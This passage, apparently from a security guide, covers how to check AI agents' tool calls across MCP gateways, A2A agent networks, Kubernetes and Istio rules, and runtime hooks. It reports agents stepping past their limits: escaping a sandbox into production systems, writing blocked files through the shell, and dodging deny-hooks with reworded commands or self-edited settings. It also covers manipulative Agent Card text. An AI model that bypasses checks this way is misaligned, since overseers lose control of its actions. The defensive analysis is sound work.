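*A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) makes the best argument for these headers. A security team might want to limit each customer organization to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute and forbid the tool in one region for test machines. When that required reading every message body, teams mostly didn't write the rule, and MCP traffic went through without it. Now a proxy can apply the rule by comparing a few headers, which ordinary proxies have been able to do for years. The proxy still has to decrypt the connection, because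 HTTPS encrypts the headers as well.

The specification allows only strings, integers and true-or-false values in headers, and it excludes values inside lists. The shop couldn't put a refund of 120.50 in a header as a decimal number, but it could store the amount in cents and send 12050. Personal data and passwords shouldn't go in these headers, since every proxy on the route can read and log them.

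Text with non-ASCII characters arrives encoded. Körbächer points out that a rule for São Paulo will therefore never match unless the proxy decodes the value first. Without decoding, a rule that forbids calls for São Paulo lets them all through, which is another reason to list the permitted values instead.

### When a proxy can trust the headers

The headers are only copies of values in the body, and the server runs what is in the body. If a dishonest client put `get_order` in the header and `update_order` in the body, the gateway would approve a lookup but the server would change the order.

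To prevent this, every server that processes the body must reject any request whose headers and body disagree, returning status 400 and error code -32020. It must also reject a request that lacks a required header, so leaving out `Mcp-Name` doesn't help an attacker. A company can check that each server rejects mismatches by sending a deliberately mismatched request to a test copy.

The proxy should reject older protocol versions. Servers may still support them, and those versions don't require servers to compare the headers with the body. An attacker could declare the November 2025 version, add a false `Mcp-Name` header and send any body they liked. Declaring the July version in the header and an older one in the body doesn't work, because the server must compare those values too.

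The version check is easy to misplace. Körbächer's sample configuration has one route for requests whose region header starts with `eu-` and a catch-all route for everything else, and it checks the version only on the first. An older client doesn't send a region header, so its requests take the catch-all route without a version check. That may be acceptable if the configuration only sends traffic to the right region, but a company that uses the same pattern to restrict calls needs the check on every route.

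Rejecting all older traffic may not be practical yet, because most of the public servers that Censys scanned in April were on a version from 2025. Körbächer suggests sending older requests to a proxy that reads the body. This keeps them working, but the proxy has to do the parsing that the headers were supposed to eliminate.

Even a trustworthy header shows only what the call is, not whether the caller is allowed to make it. According to the announcement of Model Context Protocol's July release, gateways can "authorize on headers directly". But under the proposal that introduced the headers, proxies and servers must not treat exposed arguments as trusted input for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen them.

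Both statements can be true if the gateway takes the caller's identity from the token and uses the headers only to determine what the caller is requesting. It can safely refuse `update_order` to an agent with read-only access. If the header contains a customer number, the gateway has to compare that number with the customer in the token before allowing the call.

### How many servers check each call

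*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) examined the code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript for what it calls caller identity confusion. In a typical case, a server logs in to Slack once with a powerful token and then runs calls for anyone who can reach it. An attacker doesn't need to steal the token, since the server uses it on the attacker's behalf.

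Their tool, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages:

1. It finds the code that runs when a `tools/call` request arrives. Developers register tools in many ways, and MCPAuthChecker recognizes seven of them.
2. It follows each path from that code to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way.
3. If a path contains authorization code but the analysis can't establish whether it applies to every call, MCPAuthChecker starts the server, calls the tool and observes whether the call succeeds.

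It flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. This doesn't mean that nearly half of the servers check nothing. Adding up the study's results by category gives these totals:

| Pattern | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose result the server reuses for later calls | 242 |
| Checks while running that rely on shared state or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

The totals exceed 2,846 because some servers show more than one pattern. The study's percentages imply that it classified only about 5,400 of the 6,137 servers. About 53% of the classified servers had a problem.

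MCPAuthChecker flagged 43 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, so popularity did not guarantee quality. The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Others had already reported two of the eight, which suggests that these findings are real.

To test MCPAuthChecker's accuracy, the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 projects by hand. The tool had detected about 92% of the authorization checks in the Python projects and 90% in the others. When it misses a check, it may flag a sound server as faulty, so the true number of faulty servers could be somewhat lower than its count.

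A more serious limit is that the study examined code, not deployments. The attack works only if an outsider can send calls to the server. A stdio server on one person's laptop takes calls only from the program that started it, so a missing check there is much less dangerous than on a shared server. A gateway might also check calls before they reach a flagged server. The sample came from public directories, so a company's own servers could be better or worse.

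The researchers blame the servers' developers rather than the MCP specification. They suggest creating a session when a client connects and tying the token to it. The July revision removed both the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions, so servers that follow it need to validate the token on every request. That is simpler, but a developer can still store the result of one login in a global variable and reuse it for everyone.

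### The NSA's criticisms and the July revision

The NSA based its May guidance on the November 2025 revision. Most of its criticisms of access control still apply:

| NSA's criticism | What the July revision does | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization is optional, and many implementations have no authentication | Leaves authorization optional | No |
| MCP doesn't define how to associate a session with an identity | Removes protocol-level sessions | Yes, for servers that require a token |
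| An attacker who hijacks a session can impersonate the client | Removes the session identifier, but a stolen token still works | Partly |
| Clients and servers can't exchange role-based permissions when they connect | Adds no roles | No |
| MCP has no mandatory rules for token expiry, rotation or revocation | Adds no such rules | No |
| A trusted server can gain new capabilities without new approval | Lets clients subscribe to notices of changes, but requires no approval | No |

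The NSA slightly overstated the point about tokens. The current specification requires authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens of desktop programs and similar clients, replacing the long-lived credential each time the client uses it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) doesn't list this among the changes since November, so the rule was probably already in force. However, the specification only recommends short-lived access tokens, and its rules still don't cover revocation.

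The missing roles matter most for deciding what a call may do. In one of the NSA's examples, users gave an MCP server for GitHub blanket access, so a compromised tool could copy code from a private repository into a public one. MCP lets a server request narrower scopes, but its developer has to define them, and the protocol doesn't require a separate scope for each repository or even for reading and writing. Enterprise-managed authorization lets an administrator grant access by role, but only to whole servers.

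Removing sessions also moves one risk into the call's arguments. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Körbächer warns that a malicious instruction in the model's input could exploit the handle. The server therefore has to check on every call that the handle belongs to the user identified by the token.

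### The dispute over gateways and servers

Most published arguments about where to put the check come from companies that sell one of the options. Ping Identity and Aklivity sell gateways. Cerbos and AuthZed sell software that evaluates permissions, which is useful wherever the check takes place.

Supporters of a gateway point to how companies build servers. Ping Identity argues that without a gateway, developers copy and paste the same security code into every server. Aklivity's *Centralized Auth* adds that finding out who can call what then means reading many separate implementations instead of one policy, and that each new server is another place where someone could skip the token check. MCPAuthChecker supports this, having found more than 1,200 servers with no check at all. A gateway can also protect a server whose code the company can't change, starting the day the server arrives. Snap's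 gateway shows that this works on a large scale.

According to Stacklok's *MCP server authorization for downstream access*, developers usually build authorization into a server assuming it has one user and one credential. This fails once several people share the server. Stacklok sells software for managing MCP servers, but the pattern it describes is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

The server receives every call made to it, whatever route the call took, and has the data needed for a precise decision. A gateway can't easily match either advantage. Cerbos' *What is an MCP gateway?* describes an incident in mid-2025 in which the AI feature of a work-management platform exposed data to the wrong organizations, affecting about 1,000 customers. The requests had valid credentials, but the server didn't properly check whether each user was entitled to the item requested. A gateway that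 only validated tokens would have let these requests through. To stop them, it would have needed ownership data for every item, which means either querying the server or keeping a copy of its data.

AuthZed also warns against basing the check on MCP's tool labels, such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. These labels help a client decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but a compromised agent can ignore them, so the server itself has to check who may use a tool.

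*Why a Registry + Connect Authority Beats a Gateway*, which promotes a competing design, makes the harshest criticism of gateways. It calls a gateway "mostly cost and risk" because the HAPI MCP servers it recommends already enforce policy, rate limits and logging themselves. That may be true of those servers, but many others don't enforce any of these, and for them the same argument favors using a gateway.

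Some gateways are set up only to forward traffic. LiteLLM, a gateway for models and tools, has a mode that passes the client's token to the server with no check of its own. The client gets this token directly from the server's own authorization system, so the token's audience is correct. This mode is reasonable if the server checks every call. If the server doesn't, a company that relies on the gateway for enforcement has no check.

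Other gateways authenticate callers but don't preserve their identity. Envoy AI Gateway distinguishes between whether the gateway accepts a request and whose identity the server behind it receives. A gateway can be right to accept a request and still send every call under its own account. The gateway needs to get a separate, narrower token for each server, for example by token exchange, rather than pass on the agent's original token. Agents often hold tokens that cover all the tools on all the servers, so a malicious server that received such a token could impersonate the agent on every other server (Red Hat, 2025).

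The NSA recommends caution with proxies that inspect MCP messages because they are still immature. The July headers make such proxies easier to build, but software that relies on the headers has existed for only a few months.

A third proposal is to change the protocol. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would add a registry of trusted components, mutual authentication, and identity and delegation information attached to every operation. Policy enforcement would become part of the protocol rather than an extra that developers might forget to add. The paper supports the proposal with examples and a list of the threats each mechanism is meant to stop. The changes would help only once clients and servers adopt them, and many developers haven't even adopted MCP's existing authorization rules.

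The vendors seem to disagree less than they suggest. Ping Identity and Aklivity are really arguing for a single policy, which a company can have without a single enforcement point. Each server can send the caller, tool and arguments to a shared decision point, so developers copy only one short query into each server. This is probably the best place to start for servers a company writes itself, because it gives precise decisions and covers every route, but a gateway may be the only option for servers it buys or downloads.

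Checking calls at both the gateway and the server makes sense for tools that change data or pay out money. The gateway can check whether the support agent may use `update_order`, and the server can check whether the agent may change a particular order for a particular customer. Each extra check adds some delay and another possible reason for a refusal. Both should log the same request number so that people can easily tell which one blocked a legitimate call.

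### When an agent reaches the server directly

Suppose the gateway doesn't let the support agent use `update_order`, but a developer has written the order server's internal address into the agent's code. The agent can then send the call straight to the server. The outcome depends on the design:

| Design | Call through the gateway | Direct call to the order server |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway decides, and the server accepts anyone | Gateway refuses | Server runs the call unchecked |
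| Gateway decides, and the server accepts only tokens that the gateway can get | Gateway refuses | Server refuses with 401 |
| Server decides, and the gateway only forwards | Server refuses with 403 | Server refuses with 403 |
| Both decide | Gateway refuses | Server refuses with 403 |

Some gateways also hide forbidden tools from the list the agent receives. This makes the model less likely to request them, but Cerbos' *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* points out that an agent can build its own list or call the server directly, and then only a check on each call can stop it.

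Requiring a token that only the gateway can get is a big improvement, and it takes little work if the server already validates audiences. The server doesn't need to understand the shop's refund policy, but it does have to trust the gateway completely. An attacker who steals the gateway's credential, or an agent that finds it in a configuration file, can call any tool on the server.

A check in the server works even when some routes to it are unknown. In the earlier example of a day's traffic, 9,000 calls had no matching decision. Rerouting the support agent's calls through a gateway would have covered 6,200 of them. A check inside the orders service would have covered all 9,000, including those whose route nobody had found.

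An agent that holds the database password can bypass the MCP server as well as the gateway, and then neither one checks its calls. The shop would have to take the password away from the agent or put a check in the database itself, for instance by giving the agent a read-only account.

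## Checking calls between agents on an internal network

The support agent's refund task is harder to check than its order lookup. A `get_order` call names the tool, so a gateway or the order server can check that name against a policy. The refund task is a message in ordinary language, which the refund agent's model interprets to decide what to do. Controls on the internal network can identify the sender and refuse messages from any agent other than the support agent. The refund agent, or a service behind it, still has to decide whether this customer should get $120.

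Many companies will probably face this problem. More than 150 organizations back A2A, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built it into their cloud platforms, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

### An A2A exchange from card to finished task

The support agent first fetches the refund agent's card from `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, a fixed path on the refund agent's host. If the card has a digital signature, the support agent should verify it, because anyone who can alter the card can redirect the refund requests. A valid signature shows that the card has not changed since the holder of the signing key signed it. As Ghumare notes, the caller must decide separately whether to trust that key holder with the work.

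Next, the support agent goes down the card's list of endpoints and picks the first one whose format it supports. If none matches, it stops. It gets its access token separately, since A2A doesn't cover that step. When it connects, it should check the refund agent's TLS certificate against the certificate authorities it trusts, as Red Hat (2025) explains. Then it sends the request (the names are invented):

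```http
POST /a2a/rest/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: refund-agent.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
A2A-Version: 1.0
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{"message": {"role": "ROLE_USER", "messageId": "msg-204",
 "parts": [{"text": "Refund $120 for order 48213. It arrived broken."}]}}
```

`ROLE_USER` means only that the message came from the calling side, so it doesn't identify a person. A request without the version header counts as version 0.3, the previous release.

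The refund agent authenticates the caller and would normally open a task with an identifier and a state such as `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. The support agent can check the state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the refund agent a URL to post them to. If the refund agent needs another credential or a person's approval, it changes the state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and waits. Once the task completes, fails, or is canceled or rejected, it accepts no more messages. A completed refund might return an artifact with the payment's reference number.

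### What A2A requires and what it leaves open

The 2025 A2A Protocol specification required a server to authenticate every request using the scheme declared in its agent card. Version 1.0 also requires an authorization check on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The article promotes AGNTCY's own open-source identity software for agents.

The refund agent must therefore show callers only the tasks they are allowed to see, even if they know another task's identifier. Ghumare adds that a server should return the same error for a task that doesn't exist and one that the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise, callers could discover which tasks exist by guessing identifiers.

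The specification doesn't prescribe the rules that these checks apply. A refund agent that let any authenticated agent request any refund would apparently comply.

| Question | Answer in A2A version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Who may read or cancel a task? | The server must check, using its own rules |
| Who may request a refund, and for how much? | The receiving agent decides |
| Which skill is the caller requesting? | No field in the request names it |
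| Which user is asking? | No standard field |
| What does an approval cover, and for how long? | The agent, the credential's issuer or an extension decides |
| Can a credential be valid for one task only? | No standard method |

Policies are hard to write when a call doesn't name the skill it needs. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* suggests controlling access by skill, and an agent's card can list the scopes each skill needs. But according to AGNTCY, the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the message's content. If the agent's model does this, a manipulated message could influence which rule applies. One simple remedy is to give each skill its own agent and endpoint, so that a rule about who may connect to the endpoint also controls who may use the skill.

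When a task pauses for authorization, the calling agent has to obtain it. If that agent is working on a task for someone else, it can pause that task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer who delegated a repair approves the restart of a payment service. In the shop, though, the request would reach the customer, who would want to approve their own refund, so the refund agent has to get approval from an employee.

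### Building the network rule

The shop should block every connection by default and permit only the few that its agents need. Ramhit and Khvastunov, in *Agents, MCP, and Kubernetes, Part 2*, argue that the number of agents makes this more urgent. They cite Nvidia's target of a million agents for 50,000 employees, which is 20 agents per employee, though they give the ratio as 2,000. Nobody could keep a list of forbidden connections current for that many agents.

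On Kubernetes, this policy blocks all traffic into and out of every pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program, in the shop's part of the cluster:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all
  namespace: shop
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network software doesn't support it, but the policy then has no effect. The shop should therefore test the policy by trying a connection that it should block. The policy also has to allow DNS lookups and the connection from the support agent to the refund agent. Before turning on the block, the shop can use flow records to review which other connections are in use.

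Network policies identify pods by labels or addresses, and anyone who can deploy a pod can usually choose its labels. Workload identities are harder to fake. A service mesh confirms with Kubernetes which service account a pod uses, then gives the pod a short-lived certificate with a name such as `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/support-agent`. Each agent needs its own service account, and the shop must restrict who can start pods under that account, because every pod that uses it gets the same identity.

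The mesh then has to require mutual TLS. Istio, a widely used open-source mesh, also accepts unencrypted connections by default so that companies can adopt it gradually. An administrator has to switch on strict mode to block those connections.

With identities in place, the shop can allow only the support agent to call the refund agent. In Istio, the rule looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
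kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: refund-agent-callers
  namespace: shop
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: refund-agent
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/support-agent"]
    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/a2a/rest/message:send"]
    - operation:
        methods: ["GET"]
        paths: ["/.well-known/agent-card.json", "/a2a/rest/tasks/*"]
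```

Once an allow rule applies to the refund agent, Istio rejects every request to it that doesn't match an allow rule. The support agent can read the card, send a message and follow a task, but it can't cancel a task. The stock agent can't do any of these things.

The path rules work because this endpoint uses A2A's REST format. A2A offers the same operations through gRPC, which also puts the operation in the path, and through JSON-RPC, which puts it in the message body. A JSON-RPC endpoint normally has one address for all operations, so a path rule that lets an agent send a message also lets it cancel a task. A company that wants its mesh to control individual operations should use REST or gRPC internally.

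### Enforcement with and without sidecars

In Istio's older design, each pod contains a proxy, called a sidecar, alongside the agent. The pod's network settings redirect traffic through the sidecar, so the agent needs no changes. The support agent's sidecar opens a mutual TLS connection to the refund agent's sidecar, which reads the caller's name from the certificate and checks the request against the rule. If the rule allows the request, the sidecar passes it to the refund agent. Otherwise, it responds with status 403.

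The receiving side needs to decide whether to allow a call, because an agent that can run commands with high privileges might bypass its own sidecar. Unless the agent also stole the sidecar's key, it would have no valid certificate, and the refund agent's sidecar would refuse the call. Services outside the mesh have no sidecar, so the network policy has to block unwanted connections to them.

Istio's newer design, ambient mode, has no sidecars. One proxy on each machine handles mutual TLS for all the pods there. It can check the caller's identity and the port, but it doesn't read HTTP, so it can't apply the methods and paths in the rule above. If an administrator attaches the rule to the pods, Istio blocks the traffic, which is safe but stops refunds. To use the rule, the administrator has to add a shared proxy called a waypoint and attach the rule to that.

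Requests can also bypass the waypoint. By default, it handles requests sent to the refund agent's service name. If a developer has written the pod's address into the support agent's code, requests go straight to the pod. A second rule should therefore make the machine's proxy accept connections to the refund agent only from the waypoint.

Proxies add some delay, which depends on the load, the encryption and whether they read HTTP. The shop can measure it by comparing the slowest 1% of refund requests with and without the mesh during the shop's busiest time. If each call passed through two proxies and each proxy added one millisecond, a customer's request that led to 100 internal calls in a row would take 0.2 seconds longer. Few customers would notice, because a language model often takes several seconds to answer.

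### What the rule doesn't control

The mesh treats a request for $120 and a request for $12,000 alike, since both are `POST` requests from the same caller to the same path.

The rule also doesn't take the customer into account. Diagrid's *Making Agent to Agent A2A Communication Secure and Reliable with Dapr* recommends a login check for traffic from outside and mutual TLS between agents, which Dapr provides through a helper process beside each program. The refund agent still can't identify the customer from the mutual TLS connection.

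Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes this problem in a working system at Eon, a cloud data company. Eon's assistant answers questions about company data, and the right answer can depend on who is asking, because teams define terms such as "active customer" differently. When Eon moved some of the specialist agents out of the assistant's process, it found no standard field in A2A for the user's identity.

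The engineers put the identity in the context identifier, which normally groups related messages. This works because Eon controls both agents, and the remote agent reads the data catalog with the user's own token. But the caller writes the identifier, so the shop should use a delegated token instead. Istio can verify that token's signature and match its fields.

A rule that names a service account matches every pod associated with that account, according to the *API Reference* for Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project. If the stock agent used the support agent's account, it could request refunds too. Istio's certificates also don't distinguish between pods that share an account.

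The path rule also doesn't block one way for data to leave the refund agent. It blocks the separate request that registers a web address for task updates, but a caller can include the same address in its first message, and the refund agent would then send updates there. The rule covers only incoming requests, so the shop also has to limit the refund agent's outgoing connections.

### Proxies that read A2A and MCP

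A proxy that parses A2A messages can distinguish the operations in all three formats. MuleSoft, which sells integration software, documents a gateway policy that also checks for a second access token when a task needs one. If the token is missing, the gateway itself returns a response stating that the task requires authorization.

MuleSoft's sample puts a token inside the message. Ghumare recommends sending such credentials through a separate channel, because every agent that passes the message along could otherwise read them.

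The proxy must also handle both versions of A2A. The main operation is called `message/send` in version 0.3 and `SendMessage` in version 1.0, and the official libraries have a mode that accepts both. A rule that forbids only `SendMessage` could therefore miss a `message/send` request. It is safer to list the permitted operations and refuse requests without the 1.0 version header.

Lin (2026) warns in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that an Agent Card is not an authorization decision. Operators still have to choose which cards to trust, limit which remote agents are reachable, and tie the `tenant` field to the authenticated caller. The caller fills in this field, which can route a request to a particular organization's data, so the proxy has to compare it with the token.

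Even a proxy that reads the whole message can't reliably determine what a sentence is asking for. A second language model could interpret it, but the same text might manipulate that model too. AGNTCY proposes that the caller also declare the operation in a structured field. For the refund, it might look like this:

```json
"metadata": {
  "https://shop.example/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
    "skillId": "refund-order",
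    "orderId": "48213",
    "amountCents": 12000
  }
}
```

The proxy could then refuse any declared amount above a limit. The caller wrote the declaration, which may therefore only narrow what the caller is already allowed to do. The refund agent must also refuse any work that goes beyond the declaration. Under AGNTCY's proposal, an agent that doesn't support the extension ignores the declaration, so the proxy might approve $120 while the refund agent pays the $12,000 in the text. No standard version of this extension exists yet, so the shop would have to build it into both agents.

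| Component | Calling program | Operation | Customer | Order and amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network policy | By label or address | No | No | No |
| Mesh that checks only identities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mesh with HTTP rules | Yes | With REST or gRPC | With a signed token | No |
| Proxy that reads A2A | Yes | Yes | With a signed token | Only if the caller declares them |
| Refund agent | If the mesh passes the identity on | Yes | With a signed token | Yes |

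### Kubernetes projects for agent networking

Kube Agentic Networking is developing standard Kubernetes policies for agents' calls. An `XBackend` describes a destination, such as an MCP server, and an `XAccessPolicy` lists who may call it and which MCP methods and tools they may use. The shop could use such a policy to allow `get_order` and refuse `update_order`. The project's *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking* lets an agent list a server's tools by default but not call one without permission.

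The policies can also send each request to an external authorization service. This is useful for decisions about customers, because the prototype doesn't yet accept user tokens to identify the caller.

The prototype's rules for individual resources also don't work properly yet, because MCP identifies resources by address and the prototype looks for a name. Its rules for individual operations cover MCP methods but not A2A skills, so they suit the order server better than the refund task. Kube Agentic Networking's *API design* describes the policies as early alpha, and the tool authorization proposal tells companies not to use them in production.

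Other projects address related parts of the problem. *Overhaul of Agent Gateway supporting A2A, MCP, and Kubernetes Gateway API* announces a gateway that reads both A2A and MCP. MCP Dev Summit's *Kubernetes Native Agent Discovery* (2026) lists kagent, which runs agents on Kubernetes and connects them through A2A, and Agent Sandbox, which isolates each agent and enforces a network policy. A company that needs a working control now can use Istio's identity rules and put the finer checks in its agents and MCP servers.

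### Queues and shared memory

If the refund job goes through a message queue, the two agents never connect directly, so the mesh can't block a connection between them. The mesh can still restrict who connects to the queue's broker, and the broker can let only the support agent write to the refund queue and only the refund agent read from it. But the connection shows the refund agent only the broker's certificate, so the agent can't verify who wrote a job unless the job itself contains proof.

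The support agent can provide that proof by signing each job:

```json
{"jobId": "r-5519", "from": "support-agent", "to": "refund-agent",
 "customer": "customer-7731", "orderId": "48213",
 "amountCents": 12000, "expires": "2026-12-05T15:10:00Z",
 "signature": "..."}
```

The refund agent verifies the signature with the support agent's registered key. It also checks that it is the intended recipient, that the job hasn't expired and that it hasn't processed this job number before. Without the last check, someone could copy a valid job and collect the refund twice. As with a token, the customer's identity must come from the login session rather than the model.

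A job may wait for hours, and by then the customer may have lost access or received a refund. The refund agent therefore has to apply the current policy when it starts the job. Putting the customer's access token in the queue is a poor alternative, because anyone who reads the job could use the token.

AGNTCY offers SLIM, a messaging system that encrypts messages between agents, including agents that publish and subscribe to shared channels. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the refund agent still has to decide whether the sender may request a refund.

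A shared memory store should restrict who can write to it and record the author and source of each note. Signatures can show who wrote a note but not whether the note is true. If the refund agent reads "manager approved order 48213" in the shared notes, it should confirm the approval in the system where managers record approvals before it pays.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released joint guidance, according to CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends these controls for calls between agents:

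- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with unique keys or certificates.
- Use mutual TLS for all API calls between agents and from agents to services.
- Keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorized roles, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running.
- Deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry.
- Sign authorized commands, and check that nobody has altered a task's definition.
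- Verify identity and authorization for every request through a central policy decision point.

The guidance uses an invented scenario to explain why one check at startup is not enough. A company gives a scheduling tool broad access to its support agent's systems. Attackers take over the tool, use old authorization decisions that the agent still relies on, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. In the shop, the rule for the refund agent would stop a scheduling tool that had its own identity, but not an attacker who controlled the support agent.

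The agencies overstate one benefit of mutual TLS. They recommend it "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a caller can't later deny having made a request. Mutual TLS authenticates a connection, but it doesn't leave a signature on each request that an auditor could verify afterward. Signed commands, which the agencies also recommend, can provide that signature, so signing is worthwhile for payments even over mutual TLS.

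A2A doesn't define a standard registry, so the shop could start with its inventory of agents and add each one's service account, signing key, endpoints and permitted callers. The mesh rules should come from the same records. Otherwise, the registry might list an agent as retired while the mesh still accepts its certificate. The regular comparison can catch this mismatch, as well as running agents that nobody registered.

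The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Automatic refunds, particularly large ones, may not qualify. A shop that automates refunds anyway should at least require a person's approval for high-impact actions, as the agencies advise.

### Failures of trust between agents

Little evidence of attacks through A2A has been published so far. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a set of unofficial notes, reports that the US National Vulnerability Database had no entries for A2A as of May 2026. This may be partly because the protocol is new, and the database wouldn't normally list a company's own mistakes in using A2A.

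Ghumare describes two kinds of attack on Agent Cards that the security company Palo Alto Networks reported. In one, a card imitates a trusted agent's card but gives a different endpoint, so the caller sends its work to the wrong agent. The caller doesn't check the card's signature or whether the signer is in the company's registry.

In the other, the card's description contains instructions that reach the calling agent's model. Eon's system turns each card into a tool description, so an agent's description of itself helps determine when the assistant calls it. A signature doesn't protect against malicious instructions written by the card's publisher. Eon lets administrators choose whether the assistant may pick an agent on its own or only when a user names it, which seems sensible for agents from outside the company.

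MCP has an optional extension for tasks that take a long time. The proposal for it required servers to check, on every task-related request, that the client is allowed to access the task. The security company Mindgard found that the specification published on July 28, 2026 omits this requirement. A developer who followed only the published text might let one agent read another's results, so developers should add the check themselves. Mindgard's finding concerns the text and doesn't show that anyone has exploited the omission.

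The most serious recent case involved agents that exceeded their authority rather than one agent trusting another. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents trying to complete a benchmark escaped their sandbox and reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AGNTCY attributes this to permissions that applied to the whole agent instead of a single task. Narrower permissions would have helped wherever a system checked them, but the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Containing such agents therefore also requires a sandbox and strict limits on outgoing connections.

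## Checking tool calls inside one runtime

Five of the shop's ten calls, including `send_email` and `read_attachment`, run on the support agent's own machine, where no gateway or mesh receives them. Any check has to run on that machine too, so the agent can more easily bypass or change it.

### Where the check goes

For a function in the agent's process, the check belongs in the dispatcher, between looking up the function and running it:

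```python
def dispatch(model_output, session):
    call = parse(model_output)               # tool name and arguments
    tool = tools[call.name]                  # lookup; an unknown name fails
    args = validate(tool.schema, call.args)  # checks the shape only

    decision = authorize(session.user, session.agent, tool.name, args)
    if decision != "allow":
        return refusal(tool.name)

    return tool.run(args)                    # full privileges of the process
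```

The code reads the user's and agent's identities from the session, which the program creates at login, not from the model's output. `authorize` queries a decision point, and if that query fails or times out, the code must never reach the last line. The function must also receive exactly the arguments that the check approved. If the framework fills in a default or expands a file path afterward, the function may do something that nobody authorized.

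An "allow" decision covers a function and its arguments, but it doesn't restrict what the function's code does when it runs. Huang and colleagues describe such tools as easy to integrate but barely isolated.

Every path to `tool.run` has to include the check. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes a commercial product that calls its approval check only when it authorizes a free-form task. Tools that run inside a fixed procedure, such as the one for quarterly reports, skip the check, which the paper discovered when its timer for the check recorded nothing. Skipping it may be defensible, since somebody wrote the procedure in advance. A developer can prevent such gaps by making the tool functions accessible only through the dispatcher.

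### Hooks in current agent products

Several products let a developer add this check without editing the dispatcher, by writing a hook, which is a function or script that the product runs just before each tool call. Anthropic supports hooks in Claude Code and in its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, and Snowflake supports them in the SDK for its Cortex Code agent. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime with a similar check built in. In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) connected one policy check to the hooks of both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

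| Product | What the check receives | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | The tool's input, for tools whose names match a pattern | Allow, block, change the input or add text to the conversation |
| Claude Code | The call as JSON, in a separate script | Allow, deny or ask the user; it can also change the input |
| Codex | The tool's name and input | Allow or deny |
| Snowflake Cortex Code | The tool call | Allow, deny or ask the user; it can also stop the turn |
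| Agentao | The tool, its arguments, the runtime's state and the active policy | Allow, deny or ask the user |

A developer should confirm that a refusal stops the tool, because a refusal from a LangChain callback doesn't reliably do so. Zhou ran eight scripted cases on the real Claude Code and Codex programs, covering shell commands and file edits that the policy allowed or denied. The files on disk afterward matched the policy in all eight. Zhou's design still depends on the product to send each event to the hook and enforce the hook's decision.

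The rules themselves can miss calls. One of Anthropic's sample hooks blocks writes to files whose paths end in `/.env`, where developers often keep keys. Windows paths use backslashes, so the hook lets those writes through. Zhou found a related problem in CATP's own code for Codex. The code joined a command's arguments with spaces before checking them, so a command to delete one file called `old orders` looked the same as a command to delete two files, `old` and `orders`.

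CATP writes each decision to disk before it permits a call, which would help a company measure coverage. If the write fails, it refuses the call. But if CATP finds no policy file, the check stays inactive, so deleting or misplacing the file turns it off. A call that matches no rule can also go through by default. For the shop, CATP should refuse the call in both cases.

### Why a hook alone can't contain a shell

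Anthropic warns that its sample hook doesn't run if Claude writes the `.env` file with a shell command, because the hook covers only the file-writing tools.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of gap in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, using the same model in all three. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts, but a shell command could write there in that mode. In all five runs of the task, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Shell commands also reached an internal host in all three products, although the web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address.

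The shell tool can have a hook too, but the agent may be able to get around it. Anthropic's example hook denies any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The agent could do the same thing with `rm -r -f`, or with a short Python script that it writes in one permitted call and runs in another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that checks tool calls with formal rules, but it doesn't cover the effects of shell commands either.

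An agent with a shell may also be able to change the hook. In the mode without approval prompts, all three products let the agent write to its own settings file. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the products would use the changed settings. Even so, a company should keep the hook and its settings in files that the agent's account can't write to.

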